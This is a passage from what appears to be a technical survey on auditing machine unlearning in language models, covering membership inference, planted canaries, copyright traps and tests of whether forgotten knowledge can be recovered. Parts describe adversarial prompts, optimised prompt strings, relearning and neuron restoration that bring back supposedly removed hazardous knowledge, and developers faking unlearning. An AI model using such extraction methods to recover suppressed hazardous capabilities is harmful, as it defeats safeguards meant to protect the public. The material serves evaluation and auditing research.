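Sun and colleagues object that unlearned examples may resemble neither members nor non-members, because unlearning pushes the model away from them, which does not happen to the other two groups. This can change the model's outputs or internal representations for the unlearned examples. An attack that has to choose between two labels may then call an example a non-member merely because it no longer looks like a member.

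They support this with a theorem that limits the attack's error on unlearned examples:

error on unlearned examples ≤ error on the attack's own training examples + sampling term + √(D/2)

D is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between a feature's frequency in the attack's training examples and its frequency in the unlearned examples. If that ratio is 2, D is 0.69 and the last term is 0.59. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so even a moderate mismatch between the two sets makes the limit almost useless.

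Sun and colleagues describe the resulting bias as unavoidable, but their theorem only puts an upper limit on the error, which does not show that the error occurs. The U-LiRA experiment is better evidence for their conclusion, because in it the common attack worked well on ordinary members and poorly on unlearned ones.

Their alternative, SMI, estimates the share of the forget set that the model has forgotten, written ρ, by fitting a mixture:

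features of the forget set ≈ (1 − ρ) × features of members + ρ × features of non-members

The audit reports the best-fitting value of ρ between 0 and 1. The basic version matches the spread of the features and how they vary together. A more accurate version, SMI-M, compares the distributions more flexibly.

This remedy conflicts with the argument for it, because no mixture of two groups can describe examples that differ from both. Suppose members have a loss of 2.0, non-members 2.6 and unlearned texts 9. The closest mixture is ρ = 1, so the audit would report complete forgetting, as a one-sided attack would. Without the limits on ρ, matching the average losses would give (9 − 2.0)/(2.6 − 2.0), or about 12, which would make the problem obvious.

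Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture assumption does not always hold. When they simulated a dishonest developer who faked unlearning, the estimate of ρ was far above 10, and they suggest treating such values as a sign of an anomaly. An auditor using the method should therefore report the estimate without the limits, along with how well the mixture fits.

The tests of SMI used only images, from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a related collection called CINIC-10. On retrained models, where the correct answer is 100%, SMI-M gave 90% to 94%, while the likelihood ratio attack gave 84% to 90%. SMI-M took about four seconds because it needs no reference models. For three inexact unlearning methods, SMI-M's estimates ranged from 33% to 78%, but nobody knows the true figures for those models.

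The shortfall on retrained models makes the estimates hard to interpret. A result of 90% could mean that the model has forgotten everything or that a tenth of the forget set remains. The auditor would need a retrained model's score to tell which, but part of the method's appeal was that it avoided retraining. SMI also requires access to the model's internal features and at least 20 examples of each category, so it could not test whether a model has forgotten a single article like Palmer's.

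## Planting random texts before training

An auditor who chooses comparison texts after training can never be sure that they are equivalent to the disputed text, and can rarely afford to retrain the model to check. To avoid both problems, the auditor can pick one text at random from a set of equivalent candidates before training, plant it in the training data and keep the other candidates out. Researchers call the planted text a canary.

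### The rank test

Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 strings of random characters, picks one at random, hides it in the code of a web page and keeps the other 999 secret. After a developer releases a model, an auditor computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the planted string is among the first 10, the p-value is at most 10/1,000, or 0.01.

The proof, which Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) give in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, takes only a few lines. Take any model whose training did not depend on which string the newspaper drew. The model puts the strings in some order, and only ten of them can be in the top ten. The chance that the newspaper happened to draw one of those ten is 10/1,000. With N candidates,

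P(planted text ranks k-th or better) ≤ k/N

This holds whatever the distribution of the losses, even if some strings are easier to predict than others. The auditor does not need to know anything about the rest of the training data. For an ordinary text, the false-positive rate depends on how the same model would have behaved without it, which an outsider cannot observe. If there are too many candidates to score, as with the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the auditor can rank the planted string against a random sample of the others.

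The bound holds only if the draw is uniformly random and the planted text does not influence anything else in the training data. If the newspaper had planted an invented street name and other sites had repeated it, a model could have learned the name from them. Random characters that no reader sees are unlikely to spread this way. But a site that copies the whole page might also copy the string, so a low rank shows that the string entered the training data but not which site it came from.

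### Ranks before and after unlearning

After exact unlearning, the planted string is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, as in a model that never trained on it. The auditor therefore knows the distribution of the string's rank in a retrained model without having to train one.

Suppose the string ranks 3rd in the original model, so the test clearly detects it before unlearning. The table shows three possible results afterwards. For rank r, the two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of r/N and (N + 1 − r)/N.

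| Rank after unlearning | Two-sided p-value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.006 | A trace remains |
| 412 | 0.82 | No visible trace |
| 998 | 0.006 | Unlearning has probably overshot |

A test that checked only for low ranks would pass the model in the last row. But with a retrained model, the string would be among the three highest or three lowest ranks only 0.6% of the time.

Rank 412 is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the string. The string might have ranked 900th in a model that never trained on it, in which case its rise to 412th would be due to a substantial trace left in the model.

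### Several planted texts

Planting more texts, each drawn from its own set of candidates, makes smaller traces detectable. If a model does not depend on the draws, the ranks are independent. The chance that ten planted texts all rank in the top half of their sets is then 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001, although none of those ranks would be remarkable alone.

To combine ranks, the auditor can convert each one to its position on a bell curve, add up the results and divide by the square root of the number of texts. Suppose that a remaining trace lowers the loss on each planted text by one standard deviation of its candidates' losses. At a two-sided false-positive rate of 1%, the test's power is roughly as follows:

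| Planted texts | Chance of detecting the trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 97% |

As with the AUC, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this sum, so the auditor should also count extreme ranks. By chance, about two of 20 planted texts would fall in the top 50 or bottom 50 of their 1,000 candidates, and seven or more would do so only 0.2% of the time.

### Copyright traps

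In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted mapmakers' old practice of adding fictitious streets to catch copyists. They worked with a team that was training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, and hid invented passages in thousands of public-domain books. They generated similar passages and kept them out of the training data for comparison. Existing attacks were barely better than chance at identifying which unaltered books the model had trained on, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524.

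The table shows the AUC for the traps, using an attack that divides the model's loss by a reference model's. The columns give the number of times each trap appeared in its book. The model was trained on each book twice.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
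| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

An AUC of 0.748 means that a planted trap outranks about three quarters of the unused ones on average, which is a rank of about 250 out of 1,000, so one trap would be weak evidence. But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC corresponds to a shift of about 0.95 standard deviations, and a combined test of 20 traps would have a power of about 95%.

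Traps with unusual wording were also easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits lowered the overall AUC only to 0.697.

### Data watermarks

A publisher can append the same random string to every document in its archive, then compare a model's loss on that string with its losses on fresh random strings. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) use this method in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, measuring how many standard deviations the loss on the appended string falls below the average for the fresh strings.

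In small models, marking more documents lowered the loss on the string, but marking more than 200 added little. Longer strings made the mark easier to detect because averaging over more characters makes the losses on unused strings vary less. With 256 marked documents, the mark became harder to detect as the rest of the training data grew, but larger models still learned it well.

To test a much larger model, Wei, Wang and Jia used hashes, strings of nearly random characters that software computes from files. Many hashes occurred in the forum posts used to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. One 128-character hash was more than ten standard deviations below the average after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 occurrences to produce a strong result.

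The second method replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which readers do not notice. If several publishers use it, their marks weaken each other because the model learns many of the altered spellings, but random strings did not have this problem.

A watermark string shared by all the articles in an archive cannot show whether the model has forgotten Palmer's article. If the developer unlearns only her article, the model still retains the string from the others. A deletion audit therefore needs a different string for each article.

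### Auditing with one training run

Planted texts can also give a lower bound on the ε of a privacy guarantee. Such audits used to require hundreds of training runs. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to use one:

1. Flip a fair coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train the model once and score every canary.
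3. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones left out. Make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is zero, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1. Suppose 75 of 100 guesses are correct. If the true limit were below about 67%, 75 or more correct guesses would occur less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.7.

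Steinke and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 5,000 canaries. When the auditor observed every training step, the lower bound was 1.8 for a model with a proven upper bound of 4. The bounds were much weaker when the auditor saw only the final model, especially if the training data contained many other images.

*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later version that is closer to the rank test. The auditor trains on one random member of each set of canaries, then guesses which one it was. According to *Detectability without Interference* (2026), canaries planted together can make each other harder to detect. The paper introduces a way to choose canaries that interfere less, but finds that one-run audits remain weaker than audits with many runs.

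Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted this method for their audit of unlearning. They had to repeat the training and unlearning because a guarantee that covers deleting many examples at once gives a weaker signal for each one. Their auditor makes one guess per batch of examples. Small batches worked best for testing methods without a guarantee, but the auditor needed larger batches to beat chance against certified methods.

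### Making canaries easier to detect

An auditor can plant fewer copies of a canary if it leaves a stronger trace in the model. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a design that Panda and colleagues published in 2025. The auditor finds two tokens that each occur once in the fine-tuning data but never side by side, then repeats the pair 30 times to make a 60-token text. Other pairs that meet the same conditions could serve as the unused candidates. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses a simpler design, also by Panda and colleagues, that adds several rare tokens to an ordinary text.

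*ContextLeak* also tests false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west. These are easy to recognise in a model's output, but it is hard to think of 999 equivalent statements to rank each one against. An auditor who wants an exact p-value should choose the set of candidates before choosing the canary from it.

### The Hubble models

Random planting also works with realistic text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data containing inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The texts that appeared zero times are non-members that differ from the others only by chance. The table gives the loss attack's AUC on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

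| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The choice of attack mattered most for texts with few copies. For test questions that appeared four times, Min-K%++ raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.731.

When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. Inserting the same texts only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run. An auditor should therefore plant canaries at about the same point in training as the texts they represent.

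Wei, Godbole and colleagues also used the Hubble models to test unlearning. They took texts that appeared 256 times in the largest model's training data, tried to remove half of them (the forget set) from the model and checked whether it retained the other half. They compared it with a model trained in the same way without any inserted texts. None of the three unlearning methods reduced memorization of the forget set to that model's level while preserving the rest, and all three weakened memorization of the texts the model was supposed to keep. Those texts were very similar to the forget set, so this suggests that the methods removed knowledge of a whole type of text as well as the chosen examples.

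### Canary phrases in reasoning models

A planted phrase is much less informative without unused alternatives to compare it with. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers) on biographies of 60 invented authors. Each biography had its own distinctive phrase. They then used NPO to unlearn the phrases from the model's answers.

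After unlearning, the model completed 60% of the phrases in its answers when given the first six tokens of each, down from 100% before. But 83% still appeared in its reasoning. An auditor might take this gap as evidence that the model retained phrases it no longer gave in its answers.

Li and colleagues then replaced the working with a short neutral sentence, without changing the model's weights. The share completed in the answers fell to 37%. In a second training run with a different random seed, the same replacement raised it to 100%. The scores depended heavily on the prompt's format, so the gap could not measure how much the weights retained.

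Li and colleagues also supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, and the model's first choice for the next token was still right at least 90% of the time. They do not treat this as evidence of memory either, because they had no comparison with other authors or shuffled openings. If they had drawn each phrase from a set of equivalent ones, they could have ranked it against the unused phrases under every prompt format.

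### Limits and replies

Planting cannot help with Palmer's 2019 article or any other text that a model has already trained on, although a few older texts contain random strings by accident, as the forum posts with hashes did. Planting is more useful for future models and does not require a full training run. The coin-flip pairs in OLMo 2, for example, appeared only in the last stage before post-training.

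Developers may filter canaries out before training. Removing repeated passages would eliminate most copies of a copyright trap, and quality filters might discard strings of random characters. Meeus and colleagues say that developers mostly remove duplicate documents, since searching for repeated passages takes much more computation. The common filters they considered did not affect their traps. They also hid a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard web crawler collected it. Shilov and colleagues suggest varying each copy slightly so that a search for exact repeats misses it, but concede that a determined developer could still remove the traps. Filtering reduces the test's power but does not raise its false-positive rate.

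Another objection is that canaries are often easier to memorise than ordinary text. A trace of a strange string that appeared 1,000 times does not show that the model remembers a news report it saw once. Canaries are not a reliable worst case for unlearning either, because a method that can unlearn them may still fail on ordinary text. After unlearning in the PaLM 2 experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the attack was sometimes less accurate on random strings than it ever was on private facts.

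A better reply is to plant texts that resemble the ones people will ask to have deleted. An auditor could write a burglary report and fill in the victim's name and street at random from long lists. Other combinations from the same lists would be the unused candidates. The Hubble data includes an even simpler version. Wei, Godbole and colleagues took two sentences with the same meaning and inserted one, chosen at random. A model that never trained on either would assign the higher probability to the inserted one half the time.

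A developer who recognises the canaries could unlearn them carefully and neglect everything else. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research in which a dishonest provider could cheat an earlier scheme that planted hidden triggers in the data. To prevent this, an outside party can write canaries that look like ordinary documents, randomly choose which ones to plant, and mix requests to delete them with genuine requests. The unused candidates must also stay secret, because a developer could hide traces of the planted canaries by training on the unused ones too. A third party should hold a record, made before publication, of the candidates and which ones were chosen, so that an accuser can't later pick a convenient text and claim it was planted.

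Even a well-designed test can miss a small trace. With 100 planted texts, the auditor can estimate the attack's AUC by averaging the share of unused candidates that each planted text outranks, with a margin of error of about 0.06. If the estimate is 0.50 after unlearning, the attack's true AUC for such texts is probably between 0.44 and 0.56. The loss attack had an AUC of only 0.539 on book passages that the largest Hubble model saw once, so the developer would probably pass this audit without unlearning anything. By the usual power calculation, detecting a trace this small 80% of the time with a two-sided false-positive rate of 5% would take about 400 planted passages.

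## Checking whether the information can be recovered

A membership test measures how a model responds to a particular text. Palmer may care more about whether strangers can get her address out of the model, and a model can pass the test on her article and still output the address. It may have learned the address from the website's version or a street directory, or the unlearning method may have changed only how the model responds to the newspaper's wording. Gradient ascent makes the article's sentences less probable, but someone can ask where Ruth Palmer lives without using them.

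A loss attack can also miss a single remembered fact, because it uses the average loss over the whole text. Suppose the article has 400 tokens, four of which give the address. If the unlearned model remembers the address perfectly, its loss on those four tokens is close to 0, compared with perhaps 5 per token in a model that never saw it. That lowers the average loss on the article by only 4 × 5/400, or 0.05. In the earlier example, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.2 across retrained models, so the attack would almost certainly not detect the difference.

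### Detectable but not extractable

Conversely, an attack can detect that a model trained on a text even when no realistic number of attempts would make the model output it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest on their 140-million-parameter model and calculated how likely the model was to continue the first 50 tokens of each with the correct next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, which implies a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt.

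Both results can hold because membership inference depends on how much training changed a passage's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. Suppose a 50-token passage has an average loss of 2.6 per token in models that never trained on it and 2.2 in a model that did. Training has made the passage e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as probable, which a good attack might detect. But its probability is still only e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, so the model will never produce it in practice. The average loss would have to fall to about 0.23 for the passage to appear once in 100,000 attempts.

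Hayes and colleagues report no correlation between the success of membership inference and the success of extraction. They tested 1,000 texts chosen for their high membership scores, none of which was realistically extractable, so their result does not rule out a correlation across all texts. The two attacks probably succeed for some of the same reasons. Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts were often easier to detect, and earlier research had found them easier to extract.

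Researchers use the word "memorization" for both membership and extraction results, but the two measure different things. A successful membership attack does not show that a model can reproduce a text, and a failed extraction does not show that the model never trained on it. A successful extraction does not prove membership either, because models retrained without certain sequences could still complete many of them after training on near-copies.

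### Different prompts on TOFU

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a model that passes a membership test while still giving the answers it was meant to forget. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of them.

A second language model wrote prompts for 40 questions about those two authors and reworded the prompts that failed. It used eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority and sentence completion. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as recovery.

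| Method | Forget quality | Privacy leakage | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | +29.4 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | +4.3 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | −5.4 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | −29.9 | 84.3% |

AltPO penalises the original answers and rewards plausible alternatives. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set. SimNPO had a nearly perfect score for forget quality, which measures similarity to a retrained model. Its membership-based leakage score was between −5 and +5, which counts as good on MUSE. Yet the prompts recovered about three quarters of the answers. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research blog post about the study, describes this as a gap between seeming to forget information and making it hard to recover.

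The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With only 40 questions, a high forget quality is easy to get. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often the judge would have found "recovered" answers in a model that never trained on the authors. Some answers are easy to guess. In one of their examples, the model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Al-Kuwaiti. But the model also repeated word for word a long sentence about another author's parents, which would be hard to guess.

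The judge also made mistakes. It agreed with a human reader on seven of ten responses. It counted one response as a leak although the response gave the wrong occupation for both of an author's parents, and it did not count another that answered correctly.

Even the most direct style of prompt, which simply asked for an answer based on the training data, recovered 77.5% to 82.5%. When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages without any special framing, they counted leaks in only 2.95% of responses, and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. But they detected leaks by counting words shared with the reference answer, so they may have missed correct answers in other words or scripts.

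Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, tested models that take both images and text. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions, unlearned some of the questions and then changed the order of the options. The unlearned models answered 25% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 6% for a model trained only on the retain set. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the 6% is surprisingly low, and the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone.

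Khan and colleagues also checked whether models with a weaker membership signal were closer to the retrained model, as measured by accuracy on the forget and retain sets. Across 234 unlearned models, the correlation between the attack's advantage and the distance from the retrained model was −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.06). A developer who chose the model with the lowest advantage would therefore not reliably get the one closest to the retrained model.

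### When the test supplies the answer

A recovery test can also give a positive result for knowledge that the model did not have. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that prompt or fine-tune an unlearned model to bring back what it has supposedly forgotten. Many of these tests use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stands in for hazardous knowledge.

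Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model correctly answered 64.4% of the biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy to 62.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

When a model is fine-tuned on more examples, it is harder to tell why its accuracy improves. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on questions about other authors, whom it could not have known. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might conclude that it still remembered those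 authors.

A prompt can carry information too. In one type of attack, a search program finds a string of tokens that makes the model answer correctly when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate how much such a string could hold:

- A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits.
- Specifying the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits.

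The string therefore has room for the answers, but this does not show that it contains them. In the attack under discussion, the search used fewer than ten questions, so it could not directly encode the answers to the rest.

Feng and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to find a string that worked on this model. Adding the string to questions for the original model, which had not been trained on the test, raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the string supplied knowledge. It may instead have helped the model use knowledge it already contained, since the model had not undergone any unlearning of biology. Either way, an auditor cannot attribute all of such a rise to failed unlearning.

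Whether the information seems recoverable can also depend on the answer format. With an optimised string, an unlearned model chose the correct letter for 53.9% of the biology questions but gave the correct answer in its own words for only 26.3%. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviewed twelve unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success because it doesn't measure what the model writes in open-ended answers.

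Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors limit how much information a test adds, report that amount, and give results for several answer formats. They also suggest looking for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a text exactly. If a 20-token prompt produces a 100-token passage, the model has probably supplied most of the passage itself, unless the passage is predictable, like a list of numbers. Failure to find a short prompt is inconclusive.

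### Relearning tests

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a relearning test that largely avoids this problem. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then test it on others that can't be guessed from the first set. One of their datasets pairs random names with random birth years. Learning one person's birth year doesn't help the model guess another's, so if it does better than chance on the remaining names, the information must have been in its weights before fine-tuning.

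Accuracy on the facts left out of fine-tuning returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the researchers' summary, reports that none of the techniques they tested removed a significant fraction of the information.

Later relearning tests do not always keep the two sets of facts apart. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of MUSE's forget set of news articles. The table shows how closely the models reproduced articles from the forget set before and after this fine-tuning, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was 56.3 before unlearning.

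| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS, the paper's own method | 0.9 | 26.8 |

After relearning, two of the models reproduced the articles better than the original model had. Relearning must therefore have taught them something new, and it may have done the same for NPO, whose score rose from 0.3 to 41.5. Reisizadeh and colleagues would have needed to give a retrained model the same 75 steps to find out how much of that rise was new learning. MUSE's retrained model scored 20.8 without relearning.

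With invented figures, such a comparison might look like this:

| Model | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 26% | 62% |
| Never trained on the material | 25% | 38% |

Here, fine-tuning alone explains a rise of about 13 points. The remaining 24-point difference is evidence that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge. For this comparison, both models need the same fine-tuning examples, number of steps and learning rate.

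The speed of relearning also helps show whether a model has forgotten the information. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) measures accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps of LoRA fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered quickly after unlearning with existing methods and more slowly after unlearning with the paper's own method, LOCUS. Slow relearning suggests forgetting if the model still learns unrelated subjects at a normal speed. Otherwise, the unlearning method may just have made the model harder to train.

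### Looking inside the model

Membership attacks that use the loss depend only on the model's output probabilities. A language model computes these by passing its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The final step converts the last hidden state into a score for every possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

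Reisizadeh and colleagues use this fact to prove that a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output. Suppose that storing Palmer's house number changes a model's hidden state only in a way that adds 3 to every token's score. The loss on her article would be the same whether or not the model stored the number, but someone with access to the hidden states could tell the difference. The proof doesn't show that unlearning methods produce such hidden states.

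Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such information by training a small decoder on each layer's hidden states, using 80% of the forget set's questions and answers, and testing it on the other 20%. When asked for the year of an event in a news article, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder for a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the decoders often recovered more information than appeared in the models' outputs. But a decoder can also learn information from the forget set it is trained on, so the auditor should train the same kind of decoder on a retrained model as a comparison.

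Khan and colleagues also found that unlearned models can become more like a retrained model in their outputs but less like it in their internal states. Of the 170 unlearned models that still performed well on the retain set, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations. This does not prove that those 159 models kept the information, since networks can compute similar answers in different ways.

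More direct evidence comes from individual neurons, the small units within each layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models from which developers had tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of asking the models for a letter. By this measure, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study. The comparison requires no fine-tuning or optimised prompt, so it could not have taught the models the answers.

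They also found that the methods hid answers in two ways. With some methods, any cybersecurity text disrupted the model's internal computation, somewhat like a hidden trigger. Cancelling this disruption in models treated with two of these methods raised how often the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, suppressed the answer in the last few layers. In a few models, returning several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some answers.

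In these models, comparing the full text of the answers revealed knowledge that asking for the answer's letter missed. Feng and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned unlearned models. Accuracy recovered more when they asked for a letter than when they compared the full text, particularly after NPO. An auditor therefore needs to test both ways.

### Auditing the removal of hazardous knowledge

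A developer might use unlearning to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A membership result on particular documents can't show that the model has lost this capability, because the model might have learned the same facts from textbooks and lecture notes, or be able to work them out from general knowledge. Even exact unlearning of the documents might therefore leave the capability intact. A positive membership result doesn't show that the model has the capability either, because a model can retain a detectable trace of a paper without having learned anything useful from it.

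Membership inference can help test the narrower claim that the developer filtered a list of documents out of the training data. An auditor with access to the data can search it for exact and near copies, which is more reliable. An outsider can instead compare the listed documents with matched documents that the developer is known to have left out. A clear positive result suggests that the filter missed some of the listed documents or their near-duplicates.

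A negative result is weaker evidence, because the attack would probably miss most documents that the model trained on only once. Even a test of the whole list could fail to detect that the filter let a few documents through. An outside party could check the filter more directly by planting a different random string in each of several realistic decoy documents that the filter should remove. If those strings rank unusually high in the finished model, some of the decoys got through.

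For the claim about capability, an auditor needs to test what the model can do:

- Ask new questions and set practical tasks, with both multiple-choice and free answers.
- Try to elicit the knowledge with varied prompts, and report the number of attempts and how the auditor chose the prompts.
- If users can obtain the weights or fine-tune the model, train it on some related facts and test it on others that nobody could guess from them.
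- Give the same tests to a similar model whose developer filtered out the hazardous material before training.

The comparison model shows how much of any recovery comes from the test itself. Training a comparison model takes a lot of computation, but it can be much smaller than the commercial model if the auditor also applies the unlearning method to a small model. The auditor would still have to test the commercial model for dangerous capabilities.

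Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have explored a way to avoid training a separate filtered model for each type of hazardous knowledge. Their method, GRAM, adds groups of neurons to the model and updates only those groups when training on hazardous material, so the developer can remove them later. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. An auditor would still have to check that the rest of the model had not learned the same knowledge from other texts.

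Capability tests, like membership tests, give only a lower bound on what the model retains, since a hundred failures may mean that the auditor asked badly. A developer can make failures more informative by reporting how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the capability back. If the unlearned model recovers it after 50 examples and the filtered model needs 5,000 to reach the same level, the unlearned model probably still had most of the knowledge. If both need about 5,000, unlearning has made the capability about as hard to acquire through fine-tuning as filtering would have. Whether that is safe enough depends on how dangerous the capability is and how easily an attacker could obtain 5,000 examples.

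## Copyright and data-deletion audits

A developer auditing its own model has the training data, the training code and often intermediate versions of the model. A publisher that suspects the developer of using its books usually has only the finished model. If the service reveals probabilities, the publisher can measure the loss on its texts and argue that such low losses would be unlikely unless the developer had trained on them. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the rank test for planted texts, call this kind of argument a training data proof and argue that membership inference attacks cannot provide one for a commercial model.

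### Why an outsider cannot measure the false-positive rate

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A fair accusation needs a low FPR. The publisher must show that the attack would rarely flag the text if the developer had not used it.
2. This rate describes models rather than texts. Imagine that the developer collects its data, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove the disputed text before training. The FPR is the chance that the attack flags the text in a model trained after its removal.
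3. To estimate that chance, the publisher would need many models trained on the developer's data without the text.
4. The publisher does not know what data the developer used or how it trained the model. Even with that information, it could not afford to repeat the training.
5. The publisher must therefore estimate the rate some other way, and the usual ways are unreliable.

The most common way to estimate the attack's false positive rate (FPR) is to run it on other texts that the model did not train on. Differences in date and source can spoil this comparison. It also measures how often the attack wrongly flags texts for one model, when the audit needs to know how often it would flag one particular text across models that never trained on it. Suppose that half of all models that never trained on Palmer's article give it a very low loss, so the attack flags it, while every model gives other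 unseen burglary reports a high loss. The attack's FPR for her article is 50%, but an auditor with one model would find no false positives among the other reports and would estimate the rate at zero.

The example is less damaging if someone chose the text under test at random. Zhang and colleagues show that the rank test then still has the correct error rate, because a random draw will rarely pick the one unusual text. But publishers choose which texts to dispute, and they are likely to sue over the ones with the most suspicious results.

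Auditors can also compare texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff. This can reduce date differences, but it tells a publisher little about its older books. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. If the developer last copied a newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, auditors would test articles that the developer never collected and miss the older ones that it did collect.

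Authors could instead compare a published text with their unpublished drafts. But the final version is usually more polished, so a model might assign it a higher probability even without training on it. Publication can also change the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from the training data but keeps Wikipedia. The model would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia discusses Harry Potter.

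### How far the replies go

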